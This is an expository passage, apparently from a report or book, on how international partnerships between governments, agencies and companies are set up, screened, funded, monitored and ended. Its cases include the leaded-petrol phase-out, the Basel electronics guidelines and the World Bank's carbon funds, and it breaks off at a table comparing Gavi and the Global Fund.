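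A programme is usually enough for a short project that mainly coordinates what others do, provided the partners trust the host. Hosting makes sense when outside partners insist on a vote and want to start soon. A foundation is worth the extra time and expense if the partnership will handle large sums for many years, or must make decisions that the host's member states might block. Founders can change the form later. When hosting ends, WHO transfers the partnership's logos and copyrights, so a successor can carry on under the same name.

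### How WHO screens companies

International bodies screen companies mainly to deal with conflicts of interest. WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) defines these as situations where an outside interest could unduly influence WHO's work, or where people could reasonably think so. A conflict of interest is therefore a risk and does not imply wrongdoing. The framework also covers charities, foundations and universities, and WHO can treat any of them as a company if a company effectively controls it.

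WHO's member states adopted the framework in May 2016. Together with WHO's manual, it sets out the following procedure:

1. The department that wants to work with a company checks whether the idea would serve public health and WHO's priorities. It collects the company's founding documents, the names of its board members, its sources of funding and a signed statement about links to tobacco and arms. It then writes a short description of the project.

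2. A designated official decides how thorough the check should be. Low-risk proposals go through a simplified procedure. The official may send high-risk ones to a specialist unit, for example if the project involves setting health standards.

3. The screeners carry out due diligence, which means finding out who the company is. They compare its own account with press reports, legal records and analysts' reports. WHO refuses to work with the tobacco industry, anyone who furthers its interests, or the arms industry. It decides case by case on organisations that merely do business with arms companies or receive money from them. It also takes particular care with companies whose products or policies harm health.

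4. A separate risk assessment looks at the specific project. A company might be a suitable partner for delivering medicines in an emergency and an unsuitable one for work on a treatment guideline. The risks include undue influence, an unfair advantage over competitors and the use of WHO's reputation to improve the company's image.

5. The manager of the department that proposed the project makes the final decision, usually after a recommendation from the screeners. The expected benefits have to outweigh the remaining risks as well as the time and expense.

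6. WHO publishes basic information about the company in an online register, which the company has to update every year. Member states can read a summary of the screening and ask for the full report.

7. If the company breaks the rules, WHO can issue a warning, refuse to renew the arrangement or end it. WHO must return any money that turns out to have broken the rules.

WHO does not let even approved companies pay for its work on norms and standards or lend it staff. No programme may come to depend on company money. A company cannot fund a project if it has a direct commercial interest in the result, with exceptions for clinical trials and product development. These rules also apply when a hosted partnership deals with companies. A company can sit on a hosted partnership's board only after WHO has assessed it for conflicts of interest.

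The procedure is weakest at the fifth step, because the manager who wants the company's help also decides whether to accept it. This keeps the decision with people who know the subject, and member states can inspect the file afterwards, but few governments are likely to read many of these files. The simplified procedure is also weak. The campaign group Third World Network objected in 2016 that the text did not list which projects count as low-risk and left this to a guide for staff, and the adopted version does the same. Screening also needs money and staff, which WHO (2019) reported "remain an issue".

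### The UN's guidelines on business

The wider UN has looser rules. It first issued guidelines on cooperation with business in 2000 and has revised them twice (United Nations, 2015). They apply to the UN Secretariat, funds and programmes, while specialised agencies such as WHO can choose whether to adopt them.

WHO and the UN differ mainly in which companies they exclude. WHO bans the tobacco and arms industries, whereas the UN guidelines mostly exclude companies for their conduct. They rule out companies that are complicit in human rights abuses, tolerate forced or child labour, or breach Security Council sanctions. The only products that disqualify a company are anti-personnel landmines and cluster bombs, so the guidelines don't automatically exclude tobacco companies or most arms manufacturers. UN bodies may add their own exclusions.

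UN bodies should not partner with companies that persistently ignore the UN's principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, but they may work with such a company on a project meant to change its behaviour. This exception, which WHO does not make for the tobacco industry, allows partnerships that need companies with poor records as members.

Each UN body designs its own screening procedure. At a minimum, the procedure must suit the size of the project and check every potential partner's commitment to the UN's values and its principles for business. The initial check must finish well before talks are too far advanced, and screening must continue for as long as the relationship lasts. A later common approach from the UN Sustainable Development Group gives UN bodies shared benchmarks but lets them keep separate systems, so a company that one agency has turned down may try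 another. Beisheim and Simon report that some agencies already avoid duplicate checks by hiring an outside screening firm through the Global Compact.

The UN's guidelines require a formal written agreement for every partnership with business that sets out each side's responsibilities, a timeline and measurable outputs. Founders who have written a goal like the one on handwashing already have most of what they need for this agreement.

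### When to announce

Summits put founders under pressure to announce partnerships early. Participants at a 2014 UN conference on small island states announced nearly 300. Summits also help conveners, because ministers and chief executives pay attention, the deadline forces partners to decide, and the publicity may attract others. But partners get much of the credit when they announce, before they have done any of the work.

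Preparation usually takes longer than the partners expect. BSR, a business network that runs such initiatives, puts the average time from early discussions to launch at 18 months. The figure accompanies the research for BSR's *Private-Sector Collaboration for Sustainable Development* (2018), which covered 21 collaborations and interviews with more than 40 experts. All 21 involved several companies, so a small local partnership might need less time. The figure is a planning estimate from a small sample, and BSR has a commercial reason to stress preparation.

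BSR adds that collaborations which launch faster are more likely to run into trouble early on, because they lack a strategy or participants' support. This is plausible, although rushed launches may also attract less committed partners. The record of the Johannesburg partnerships is consistent with this. Only 15% of them indicated a budget plan and 5% disclosed a memorandum of understanding, according to Pattberg and Widerberg, and many later faded.

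A convener who wants to launch at a summit in September should therefore start talks by about March of the previous year. Before the announcement, the partners should have signed the goals, secured money for at least the first year and finished screening the companies. A hosted partnership also needs the host's approval, which at WHO means waiting for a meeting of its Executive Board.

If the partners can't sign an agreement before the summit, they can announce that they are in talks and name the date by which they will publish a signed agreement. This attracts less attention than a launch but gives outsiders a deadline to hold them to.

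## Keeping a partnership going: money, secretariat, monitoring and ending

A partnership that launches with one year of funding has to start raising the next year's almost immediately. The source of the money affects how far ahead the partners can plan and who has a say in what they do.

### Five ways to pay for a partnership

Partnerships can draw on five main sources, and many combine several of them.

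| Source | Effect on independence | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Project grants, which pay for a named activity | The donor chooses the activity | Secure until the project ends, then nothing |
| Membership fees | No single payer dominates, but the secretariat may hesitate to punish members who pay its salaries | Fairly steady, unless members leave |
| Donor replenishment, a periodic conference at which donors pledge money for the next few years | The largest donors gain influence before each round | Good within the period, with a possible sharp drop at the end |
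| Earned income from services or products | Little dependence on donors, more on customers | As uncertain as the market |
| The core budget of an international body | The body's member states have control | Steady, but exposed to cuts in the whole body's budget |

Whether money is restricted or unrestricted often matters more to the people who run a partnership. Restricted money can be spent only on the activity the donor named, while unrestricted money, also called core funding, can be spent on anything, including the accountant, the annual meeting and the months between two projects. Donors have reason to prefer restricted money because they can show what it bought. A partnership can therefore take on more projects and still struggle to pay its director.

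A partnership that relies on earned income may need a market that doesn't exist yet. Oro Verde, a partnership for responsibly mined gold in Colombia, planned to support itself through sales, but its auction of certified gold drew too few bidders. The Registry of Socio-environmental Responsibility counted on international payments for protecting forests. When the payments didn't come, it turned to contracts with companies. Both cases appear in a chapter on durability by Amanda Sardonis and Henry Lee in Andonova, Faul and Piselli's *Partnerships for Sustainability in Contemporary Global Governance* (2022).

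A partnership can also make donors' promises firmer. In the volume's *Conclusion*, Andonova, Faul and Piselli describe how the World Bank required participants in its carbon funds to give it unconditional promissory notes (written promises to pay). The Bank also announced in advance the minimum total each fund needed. This works much like a minimum-participation clause, because it reassures each donor that others will pay too.

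### A worked budget: the Global Water Partnership

The Global Water Partnership (GWP) is a network of more than 3,000 organisations that promotes better water management. The Swedish government hosted its secretariat in Stockholm. The main figures in GWP's *Annual Financial Report 2023* are as follows.

| Item, 2023 | € million |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted income | 5.50 |
| Restricted income | 7.02 |
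| Total income | 12.52 |
| Secretariat costs | 1.59 |
| Reserve fund at the end of the year | 1.32 |

Secretariat costs were about 13% of income. The full wage bill was higher, because restricted money paid for 17 of the 34 staff, whose jobs therefore depended on particular projects. This dependence had grown since 2019, as restricted income rose from €4.1 million and unrestricted income fell from €6.2 million.

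GWP spent about €1.04 million a month in total, so its reserve would cover about five weeks of spending. It would cover ten months of secretariat costs alone. The most useful comparison is with spending outside restricted projects, which came to a little over €6 million and included support for the regional offices. The reserve would cover about two and a half months of that.

Even that figure was optimistic, because the reserve was not cash. GWP had €2.42 million in the bank at the end of 2023, but it owed €1.08 million to its bank and held €1.31 million that donors had paid in advance for future work, which left only about €30,000. Much of the reserve was money that others owed to GWP, including €1.37 million from donors, so it would be least useful when donors stopped paying.

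Suppose a donor that supplied a hypothetical 40% of GWP's unrestricted income left without notice. GWP would lose €2.2 million a year, more than the whole secretariat cost. If it could turn its reserve into cash, it could fill the gap for about seven months, or about 14 months if the donor's share were 20%. With the 40% share, a partnership that needed six months to find a new donor and three to give staff notice would have to start cutting almost immediately.

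By GWP's own account, its difficulties began before any donor left. From March 2023, funders withheld payments while they waited for an audit, and GWP used bank credit to keep operating. From July, they paid one month at a time, after monthly reports and audits. In its *Response to Svenska Dagbladet's article published on 25 October*, GWP said the auditors had found no corruption, only problems with policies, procedures and management routines.

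In autumn 2024, after the newspaper's series on GWP's problems, Sweden decided to stop hosting the organisation. GWP's income for the year was €7.73 million, 38% less than in 2023. It spent €8.40 million and covered about half of the deficit from its reserve. According to the minutes of its *24th Annual Meeting of the Sponsoring Partners* (2025), the auditors questioned whether GWP could keep operating (a "going concern" issue) because nobody had confirmed any unrestricted funding for the coming years. They still expected to approve the accounts. A partnership can get a clean audit while running out of money, because auditors approve accounts when the figures are reliable.

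Sweden had also paid the office rent, reimbursed taxes on staff salaries and provided residence and work permits. A budget that lists only grants would miss most of this support. GWP survived the loss of its host and has since moved its main headquarters to Windhoek, Namibia. Other partnerships should estimate the cost of replacing everything their host provides and include it when they decide how large a reserve they need.

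### What the secretariat does

A secretariat calls meetings, prepares decisions, keeps the accounts, raises money, reminds partners of what they promised and does work that no partner is responsible for. Alianza Shire, a partnership that brought electricity to a refugee camp in Ethiopia, gave this role to a technology centre at a Madrid university. The other partners were the Spanish aid agency, the UN refugee agency, a Norwegian charity and three companies. The centre made sure that the partnership's three committees met regularly, took on work that didn't clearly fall to anyone else and evaluated the results. Sardonis and Lee say this neutral facilitator was particularly important to the pilot, which reached 8,000 refugees. They also report that evaluating to academic standards was sometimes too slow for a project that needed quick feedback.

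Much of the secretariat's work is replacing contacts who have left their jobs. If a partnership deals with 20 officials and managers, and each changes jobs every three years on average, it loses about seven a year. The person who signed the agreement knew what the organisation hoped to gain and may have staked some reputation on it. A successor inherits the obligations and gets little credit for someone else's idea. The ministry or firm formally remains a partner, but it sends a more junior person to meetings and answers emails more slowly.

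The secretariat can limit the damage from staff turnover if it has two contacts in each organisation, keeps a written record of why each partner joined and briefs new people in their first weeks. Getting the commitment into the ministry's regular budget or the company's annual plan protects it better, because whoever takes over then has to decide to stop it.

Turnover in the secretariat itself can be worse. GWP had five executive heads between late 2022 and February 2025, two of them interim. The last of these told GWP's sponsoring partners that five years of changing leaders had created an unstable working environment and a lack of long-term commitment.

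### Monitoring, and what each kind can support

A sanction needs evidence that the accused partner can't easily dispute. This gives a rough ladder, in which better evidence allows a stronger response.

| Monitoring | Strongest reasonable sanction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partners report privately on themselves | A reminder | Nobody else can tell whether the report is true |
| The secretariat publishes the reports and a list of those missing | Public listing | Anyone can see that a report is missing |
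| The secretariat or other partners compare the reports with documents and data | Suspension until the partner corrects the problem | There is evidence, but the people who judge it may be rivals |
| An outside body checks records or visits sites | Expulsion, after the partner has had a chance to reply | The evidence is independent |

A partnership can expel members that refuse to report at all, as the UN Global Compact does, without having to judge the content of reports. But a poor performer can avoid expulsion by submitting any report, and harsh penalties for bad results would only encourage partners to leave those results out.

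As with Responsible Care, self-reported results are weak evidence of a partnership's effect. In its *GWP Progress Review 2024* (2026), GWP estimates that it influenced investments worth about €142 million in 2024. An important part of this was a $94.9 million farming project that the Green Climate Fund approved and the UN's food agency is responsible for. GWP may well have helped, but the total doesn't show how much would have been invested anyway.

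The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative uses a stronger method. Companies report what they pay to governments for oil, gas and minerals, governments report what they receive, and an independent auditor compares the two. A false figure is likely to show up unless both sides agree on it. But the audit can only show that the reported payments and receipts match, not that corruption has fallen. Some of the studies that Fraser and Carbonnier reviewed found less corruption in member countries, while others found no effect. The certification of chemical firms had a similar limitation. Partners should therefore decide what result they need to verify before they pay for verification.

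Expulsion is also costly for the members who remain. In the invented industry used earlier, firms gain from staying only if the partnership covers at least 60% of the market. Suppose it covers 65% and expels a firm with 10%. Coverage falls to 55%, and each remaining member now loses $0.25 million a year by staying. A partnership close to its threshold therefore can't expel a large firm without giving the others a reason to leave, and the large firms will know this. It can instead suspend a firm's vote and its right to use the logo while its obligations continue. Coverage then stays the same unless the firm leaves in anger.

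Donors can withhold money, as GWP's did in 2023. This is often the quickest sanction, and it works well against a secretariat or a charity that depends on grants. It has little effect on a company that funds its own participation.

### The survey of 27 award finalists

Andonova and colleagues treat durability as a minimum condition, meaning that a partnership has to last long enough to pursue its goals. Sardonis and Lee studied durability among finalists for the Roy Family Award, which Harvard Kennedy School has offered every two years since 2003 to cross-sector environmental partnerships. They wrote to 134 people from 37 partnerships that were finalists between 2003 and 2016. People from 27 partnerships replied, and 44 of the 49 replies were complete enough to use.

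The opening question was whether the partnership still operated, and partners in four partnerships contradicted each other. About a third of the finalists on Sardonis and Lee's list were still operating, about a third had ended, and the status of the rest was unknown. Of the 11 finalists from 2003 and 2005, four had ended and the status of the other seven was unknown. Five of the seven finalists from 2016 were still operating.

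Political change and a lack of lasting finance each came up as a challenge in six of the 27 partnerships. In the volume's concluding chapter, Andonova and colleagues write that the finalists "overwhelmingly" described a lack of lasting finance as the main barrier, but the survey counts don't support this.

Respondents whose partnerships still operated also described what had changed. They most often cited a change in the people or structure in charge, which did not seem to cause much disruption. One respondent wrote that the leaders of all the participating companies had been replaced but the enthusiasm remained. This is reassuring but weak evidence about turnover, because Sardonis and Lee put the question only to respondents whose partnerships had survived, which excludes any that collapsed when their leaders left.

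Surveying finalists creates a wider bias, because a partnership had to show concrete progress towards its goals to reach the final. The sample therefore leaves out partnerships that never started work. Finalists could also use Harvard's recognition to attract money and partners, which may have helped them last. The people who could not be found or did not reply probably include many whose partnerships had ended. All three problems make partnerships look more durable than they are. The survey therefore can't give a survival rate for partnerships in general, though it does suggest that a promising start doesn't guarantee that a partnership will last.

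Sardonis and Lee use three case studies to argue that partnerships do better when they can adapt. The one that failed was the Noel Kempff Mercado Climate Action Project in Bolivia. An American conservation group and a Bolivian one raised money from three energy companies, paid logging companies to give up their rights and roughly doubled the size of a national park. In return, the energy companies were to receive 51% of the carbon credits and the government 49%, over 30 years. Evo Morales became president in 2006, and his government came to oppose selling the credits. The energy companies left around 2012, and all activity ended in 2016.

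Sardonis and Lee fault the partners for not preparing for such a change and for not approaching the new government while it was still willing to renegotiate. They may be right, but they cite only one interviewee for the view that earlier talks were needed, and a government that rejects the business model may leave little of the partnership to adapt. The reasoning may also be circular, because it is easy to call a partnership adaptable once it has survived. A better test would rate partnerships on adaptability at the start and then see which survive.

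### Planned endings

Most partnerships exist to do a particular job, so ending one is not in itself a failure. There are four main ways to plan an ending.

A sunset date is a date on which the partnership closes unless the partners vote to renew it, so somebody has to make the case for continuing. Without that deadline, few people have a reason to propose closure, because the staff would lose their jobs and the partners would have to explain the result. However, good staff may leave early, and a reluctant firm can wait for the partnership to expire. An outside review a year before the date gives the partners something to base the vote on and the staff some warning.

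Handover to a government suits services that people will need indefinitely. Mexico City's Metrobús, another of the three case studies, began when foundations, charities and city officials planned a bus line with its own lanes. The owners of more than 200 small buses on the route were one obstacle, and they became part owners of a company that would operate the new line. The first line opened in 2005. The government paid for most of the later ones, and the original funders and charities gradually withdrew. By the time of the study, Metrobús was a public agency with seven lines and about 1.5 million passengers a day. The original partnership had largely dissolved, so anyone counting surviving partnerships could easily record one of the best results in the sample as a failure.

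Andonova and colleagues list the Galápagos wind power partnership, along with Metrobús, among those whose exit strategies strengthened local institutions enough to continue the service. The partnership had to lower its target for cutting fossil fuel use on San Cristóbal island from 50% to 30% because demand for electricity rose, but it left behind a working system and someone to run it.

Merging two partnerships makes sense when they ask the same donors for money and the same ministries for data. It saves the cost of one secretariat. But the smaller partnership's goal can easily disappear unless the merged body gives that goal its own budget and target.

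Closing a partnership is right when the job is finished, or when the partners have learned that they can't do it. Closure costs money for notice periods, a final audit and data storage. As the WHO rules on hosting show, the partnership itself may have to pay, so partners can't close it properly if they wait until its money has run out.

The Bolivian project shows that even a failed partnership can leave lasting benefits if its founders plan ahead. By 2005 it had verified only about 1 million tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide emissions, compared with the 7 million expected over 30 years. But the park kept its additional land, and the partners had set up an endowment to pay for the park's management, which was reportedly still in use after they had all left. By contrast, a partnership between FedEx and the Environmental Defense Fund aimed to replace 30,000 delivery trucks with hybrids in ten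 years. It won the Roy Award, but hybrids remained too expensive and FedEx did not meet its commitment.

A partnership can describe almost any ending as a completion, so outsiders need to look for evidence. These signs help to distinguish completion from abandonment:

- A named body has taken over the remaining work and has money for it in its own budget. A statement that partners will "carry the work forward" is not enough.
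- The partners have published their results next to the original goals, including the goals they missed.
- They announced the end while there was still money to pay staff and creditors.
- The data and guidance are still available, and somebody is responsible for them.
- All the partners give the same answer when asked whether the partnership still exists. If they disagree, nobody has really decided to end it.

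## The record in environmental bodies

The campaign against leaded petrol passes most of the tests for a completed partnership. It had one published goal, and since July 2021 no country has sold leaded petrol for road vehicles. Results were more mixed when the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, wrote guidelines with electronics makers, and when the World Bank set up funds to buy carbon credits.

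### The end of leaded petrol

From the 1920s, refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to raise its octane level, which gave engines more power. The exhaust spread through the air, and the lead in it impaired children's mental development and contributed to heart disease in adults. The United States, China and India had stopped using leaded petrol by 2002, but 117 countries had not, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*.

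In June 2001, representatives of 25 sub-Saharan African countries met in Dakar, Senegal, and declared their support for ending the use of leaded petrol by 2005. The World Bank, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sponsored the meeting, and the oil industry's environmental association, Ipieca, helped pay for it. The following year UNEP, the US government, Ipieca and others launched the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles at the Johannesburg summit. EPA's *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), an evaluation by outside consultants, describes how the partnership worked.

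UNEP ran the secretariat from Nairobi. The partnership grew to more than 100 members, including governments, ExxonMobil, a trade association for makers of emission controls and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group. Members paid no fee and had no specific duties. As of 2011, the partnership had never received an objection to an application.

The lead campaign was cheap. The whole partnership received about $11.4 million between 2002 and 2011, including UNEP's in-kind contributions, and spent roughly $6 million of it on lead. The US government, UNEP and the European Union gave the most. The campaign had supported 77 countries by 2009, at less than $80,000 each, though this figure excludes what refineries spent and much of the partners' staff time. UNEP kept most contracts to $35,000 or less so that work could start quickly. In Kenya, the partnership trained 346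 petrol station attendants, ran a publicity campaign and tested people's blood for lead. A quarter had levels above WHO's threshold for action.

The partners deliberately kept monitoring weak. Governments declared themselves lead-free by letter, and the partners decided against official verification or penalties for false claims because they thought these would discourage governments from joining. They did compare the letters with a commercial database and test some fuel. False claims were also fairly risky because anyone with access to a laboratory could test a litre of petrol. The secretariat published maps of the countries that still used leaded petrol, and officials told the evaluators that they had not wanted their countries to be the last in the region.

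### Why switching was easy

Much of the expensive work was finished before the partnership began. In 1970 the US Congress required new cars to cut their emissions by 90% by 1975. Car makers responded with catalytic converters, which turn toxic exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the catalyst and stops it working, so refiners had to supply unleaded petrol. Car makers invested billions of dollars in the change, mainly to meet rules on pollutants other than lead. By 2002 they had a reason to want unleaded petrol sold everywhere, because their cars needed it.

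Refineries bore most of the remaining cost. Studies from the 1990s put it at 1 to 3 US cents per litre, and EPA later gave a range of less than 0.1 to 2 cents. At 2 cents, a driver who used 1,000 litres a year would pay an extra $20. Refinery upgrades often paid for themselves through better efficiency. A Thai study valued the health benefits of the country's switch at $280 million, compared with costs of $8 million.

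Countries that imported all their petrol could switch by ordering unleaded petrol instead, and some did so within weeks. As more countries changed over, unleaded petrol became cheaper and easier to buy, which lowered the cost of complying in the participation condition. The competitive loss was also small, because a national ban applied to every seller in the country at once.

The partnership therefore mainly tried to persuade governments to act, and did not need oil companies to give up sales while their rivals kept selling. One obstacle was a common belief that unleaded petrol would damage the valves of older cars. The partnership set up a technical working group on this and repeatedly had to correct the claim.

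Innospec, formerly called Octel, was the last maker of the lead additive. It was bound to lose if the partnership succeeded, and it stayed out. In March 2010 it pleaded guilty in a US court to bribing Iraqi officials, and its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London to conspiring to bribe officials in Indonesia, in both cases to protect sales of the additive. Some of the money in Iraq was used to ensure that a competing additive, MMT, failed a field test. Iraq was among the last countries to give up leaded petrol.

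Other firms stood to gain, including Afton Chemicals, which makes MMT, a substitute for lead that contains manganese. A UNEP brochure (2014) lists Afton among the partnership's donors. MMT has raised health concerns of its own, but the lead campaign didn't cover the safety of substitutes, and some people told EPA's evaluators that it should have. Limiting the campaign to a single goal made agreement easier, but it also suited a donor that sold one of the substitutes.

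### How much the partnership caused

Sub-Saharan Africa met the Dakar deadline. EPA's fact sheet *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2007) reports that all 49 countries in the region had stopped refining and importing leaded petrol by the end of 2005. The partners then set a global target of 2008, which they knew some countries would miss. Thirteen countries still used leaded petrol in 2009, and six still did in January 2011. The last country, Algeria, stopped using it 13 years after the target date.

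David and Hazel Todd, who evaluated the campaign for UNEP in 2010, estimated that sub-Saharan Africa would have taken ten years instead of five without the partnership, and called this estimate very conservative. EPA was a founder and major donor, and its consultants did not test the estimate. The consultants assumed from the start that the campaign had worked, and most of the 41 people they interviewed had been involved in it.

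There are reasons to be careful with the Todds' figure. African governments had set the 2005 date before the partnership existed, and the World Bank had run its own programme on the subject since 1998. Leaded petrol was already in steep decline globally. It fell from more than half of the petrol market in 1996 to a negligible share by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. Latin America had mostly switched to unleaded petrol before the partnership became active there. Of the 117 countries that still used leaded petrol in 2002, the partnership supported 86, so 31 stopped without its direct help.

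The partnership still probably saved sub-Saharan Africa several years. Governments can easily sign a declaration and then fail to act on it, and many officials first learned about the health evidence at the campaign's workshops. There is much less evidence for other regions.

UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says that ending leaded petrol will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. These figures come from a study that UNEP commissioned, and EPA declined to endorse an earlier version of the study's findings. The figures also cover the worldwide phase-out, including countries that finished before 2002, so they don't measure what the partnership achieved.

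The partnership's work on sulphur is a useful comparison because it had the same secretariat and many of the same members. In December 2005 the partners agreed on a limit of 50 parts per million for petrol and diesel. The East African Community adopted that limit for diesel in January 2015 and for petrol in 2019. Progress elsewhere has been slower, and UNEP reports that levels in developing countries may still reach 10,000 parts per million, compared with 10 in richer ones. One reason is probably that removing sulphur usually requires expensive new refinery equipment. Even with a good secretariat, the partnership evidently could not bring about this change as quickly as a cheaper one.

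### The Basel Convention and old electronics

The Basel Convention, adopted in 1989, requires exporters of hazardous waste to get the importing country's consent before shipping it. Its rules on shipment did not cover how to collect old phones safely or take a computer apart. In December 2002 the treaty's member governments launched the Mobile Phone Partnership Initiative with leading manufacturers, including Nokia, Motorola and Samsung. In 2008 they added the Partnership for Action on Computing Equipment, which brought together computer makers, recyclers and public bodies. Companies and governments paid for the work mainly through voluntary contributions.

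The phone partnership produced guidelines on collection, refurbishment, recycling, product design and cross-border shipment. Member governments adopted them provisionally in 2006 and in full in 2011. They adopted most of the computing guidance in 2013 but held back the section on shipment.

The disagreement was over when used equipment becomes waste. A working laptop sent abroad for resale is a product, and a crushed one is waste, but a faulty laptop sent for repair could be either. If it counts as waste, the exporter may need consent for the shipment. Manufacturers wanted to send faulty equipment to foreign repair centres without waiting for consent. Some importing countries feared that traders would dump scrap by labelling it "repairable".

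The companies had little to lose by taking part. The guidelines were not binding, so a firm that helped write them did not have to bear costs that its rivals avoided. It also gained a better reputation and a say in a definition that affected its business, so well-known firms were fairly easy to recruit.

The partnerships clearly produced the guidelines, and adoption gave governments and recyclers an agreed text. The partnerships' effect on how old electronics are treated is much harder to establish. Manufacturers can report how many phones they collect, but much equipment passes through second-hand dealers and informal workshops that never report to anyone. A fall in pollution at one site could also mean the work has moved elsewhere.

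In 2019, governments set up a follow-up partnership covering a wider range of electronic waste and a separate partnership on plastic waste. In 2022, they amended the treaty to require the importing country's consent for cross-border shipments of all electronic waste, hazardous or not, starting on 1 January 2025. Exporters can no longer avoid this requirement by claiming that their scrap is harmless. The amendment did not settle when used equipment becomes waste, so the distinction between repair and disposal still matters as of 2026.

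### The World Bank's carbon funds

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 allowed industrialised countries to meet part of their emissions targets by paying for reductions elsewhere. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, kept out of the atmosphere. At the time, governments had not worked out how to measure, check or sell such credits.

The World Bank launched its Prototype Carbon Fund in 2000 with money from 17 companies and six governments. The participants wanted cheap carbon credits and early experience of the market. In a chapter of the volume edited by Andonova and colleagues, Axel Michaelowa, Katharina Michaelowa and Andonova trace what followed.

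The fund's staff and advisers wrote standard documents for each stage of a project, from the first proposal to the contract of sale. They also proposed ways to calculate a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The number of credits depends on the gap between the baseline and the project's actual emissions. If the baseline is too high, a project can earn credits for reductions that never happened. The Clean Development Mechanism was the UN scheme that issued credits for projects in developing countries, and its regulators rejected many of the Bank's methods.

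More funds followed, including one for small community projects in 2003 and one for forests and land in 2004. The Clean Development Mechanism excluded the protection of existing forests, so it offered no market for credits like those from the Bolivian park project.

Trading grew quickly from 2005, when companies covered by the European Union's emissions trading scheme began to buy credits to meet their legal obligations. The Bank then shifted from small pioneering projects to very large purchases. It organised the Umbrella Carbon Facility, a fund that pooled $750 million to buy 130 million credits from two of the largest projects on the market. That came to about $6 per credit, compared with an average of $11 for smaller deals in 2006.

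### Cheap credits from an industrial gas

The credits were cheap because the projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from the manufacture of a common refrigerant, HCFC-22. Under the rules at the time, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of refrigerant and produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product, a typical proportion. If it burns the waste gas, it earns

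3 × 11,700 = 35,100 credits.

At $6 each, these credits are worth $210,600, or about $2,100 for every tonne of refrigerant. Burning the gas cost well under a dollar per credit, so nearly all of this was profit. Michael Wara, an American researcher, pointed out in 2007 that factories could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant than customers wanted in order to have more waste gas to destroy. Regulators restricted the credits to older factories and limited the volume, which reduced the problem but did not end the controversy.

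The climate benefited when factories burned gas they would otherwise have released. But buyers paid several times what the burning cost, and governments could have required factories to burn the gas or paid only for the equipment. The large supply of cheap industrial-gas credits also made it harder for costlier projects, such as small energy schemes in poor countries, to compete.

Campaign groups turned against the market, and the European Union barred industrial-gas credits and later most others. Confidence had already fallen after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference failed to agree on a new regime. By the end of 2012, credit prices had dropped by 95%. Andonova and colleagues conclude that the Bank's funds succeeded in starting carbon markets, but that investments such as the HFC-23 projects could undermine political trust in those markets.

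Early investors did badly compared with those who waited. A government that bought credits in 2013 paid roughly a tenth of what it would have paid through one of the Bank's funds in 2003 or 2004. Many projects also delivered fewer credits than forecast. The Bank kept paying the prices it had agreed on, while many private buyers stopped doing so. It also offered some methane projects a guaranteed minimum price, which helped keep part of the market operating.

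The Bank started again after the Paris Agreement of 2015, but companies did not return as funders. Its Transformative Carbon Asset Facility aimed for $500 million and had raised $210 million, all from governments, when the Michaelowas and Andonova wrote in 2022. They also found that the newer schemes were less open, publishing no annual reports or details of individual projects. They were most concerned that the Bank now wanted to sell credits from projects it was already financing. These projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, in which case the credits represent no additional reduction. Governments agreed on the remaining detailed rules for trading under the Paris Agreement in November 2024, so as of 2026 such credits have a clearer legal framework, but estimating what would have happened without them is still a problem.

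The Bank's main contribution was a working set of procedures. Its project documents became the model for the whole market and made it grow faster. Most of the demand came from European law and collapsed when that law changed. The Netherlands had started its own programmes to buy credits in the early 2000s, and closed them once the Bank's funds gained momentum. A market would therefore probably have developed without the Bank, though more slowly and perhaps on different terms. A group of lawyers from rich and developing countries had drafted an alternative sales contract, but it lost out to the Bank's version, which favoured industrialised countries.

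### Comparing the three

| | Leaded petrol | Phones and computers | Carbon funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitute? | Yes, already in use in many countries | Partly: safer recycling existed, but informal work was often cheaper | Yes for HFC-23; it varied for other projects |
| Buyer? | Yes, all drivers, at little extra cost | Partly: valuable metals and working parts paid for some recycling | Yes, while European law let companies use the credits |
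| Can outsiders observe the result? | Yes, by testing fuel | Adoption of the guidelines, yes; what happens to the waste, rarely | Measured emissions, often; the baseline, never directly |
| Legal backstop? | National bans | A treaty on shipments, stricter since 2025 | Kyoto targets and the European trading scheme |
| What the partnership probably caused | A faster switch, by perhaps five years in sub-Saharan Africa | The guidelines, with an unknown effect on practice | Common procedures and an earlier start to the market |

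Binding rules mattered in all three cases. Stakeholder Forum and UNEP similarly observe that voluntary partnerships seem to work best with national regulation behind them, though they don't test this. A ban on leaded petrol directly required the result the partnership wanted, but the European trading scheme required companies to hand in enough permits or credits, which helps the climate only if each credit represents a real reduction in emissions.

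The partners' interests also differed. Car makers and most refiners could profit, or at least avoid a loss, when lead was removed from petrol. Sellers of HFC-23 credits earned more when more credits were issued, whether or not the baseline was right, and the companies that bought the credits wanted a low price. Neither buyers nor sellers had much reason to question the baseline, so regulators and outside critics had to do it.

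## The record in health bodies

Health has the largest and longest-lived multi-stakeholder partnerships. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative dates from 1988, Gavi from 2000 and the Global Fund from 2002, and Gavi and the Global Fund each raise roughly $10 billion in each funding round. Donors pay for most of the products, so companies don't have to rely on what poor patients can afford. Doses, bed nets and people on treatment are also much easier to count than avoided carbon emissions. Companies also sell to these partnerships. A vaccine maker that works with Gavi gains a customer and loses little to rivals that stay out, whereas a chemical firm in Responsible Care had to spend money on its plants.

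### How Gavi and the Global Fund work

Many seats on the boards of the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund belong to constituencies, groups that choose their own representative. Several donor governments may share one seat and have to agree on a position before each meeting.

| | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
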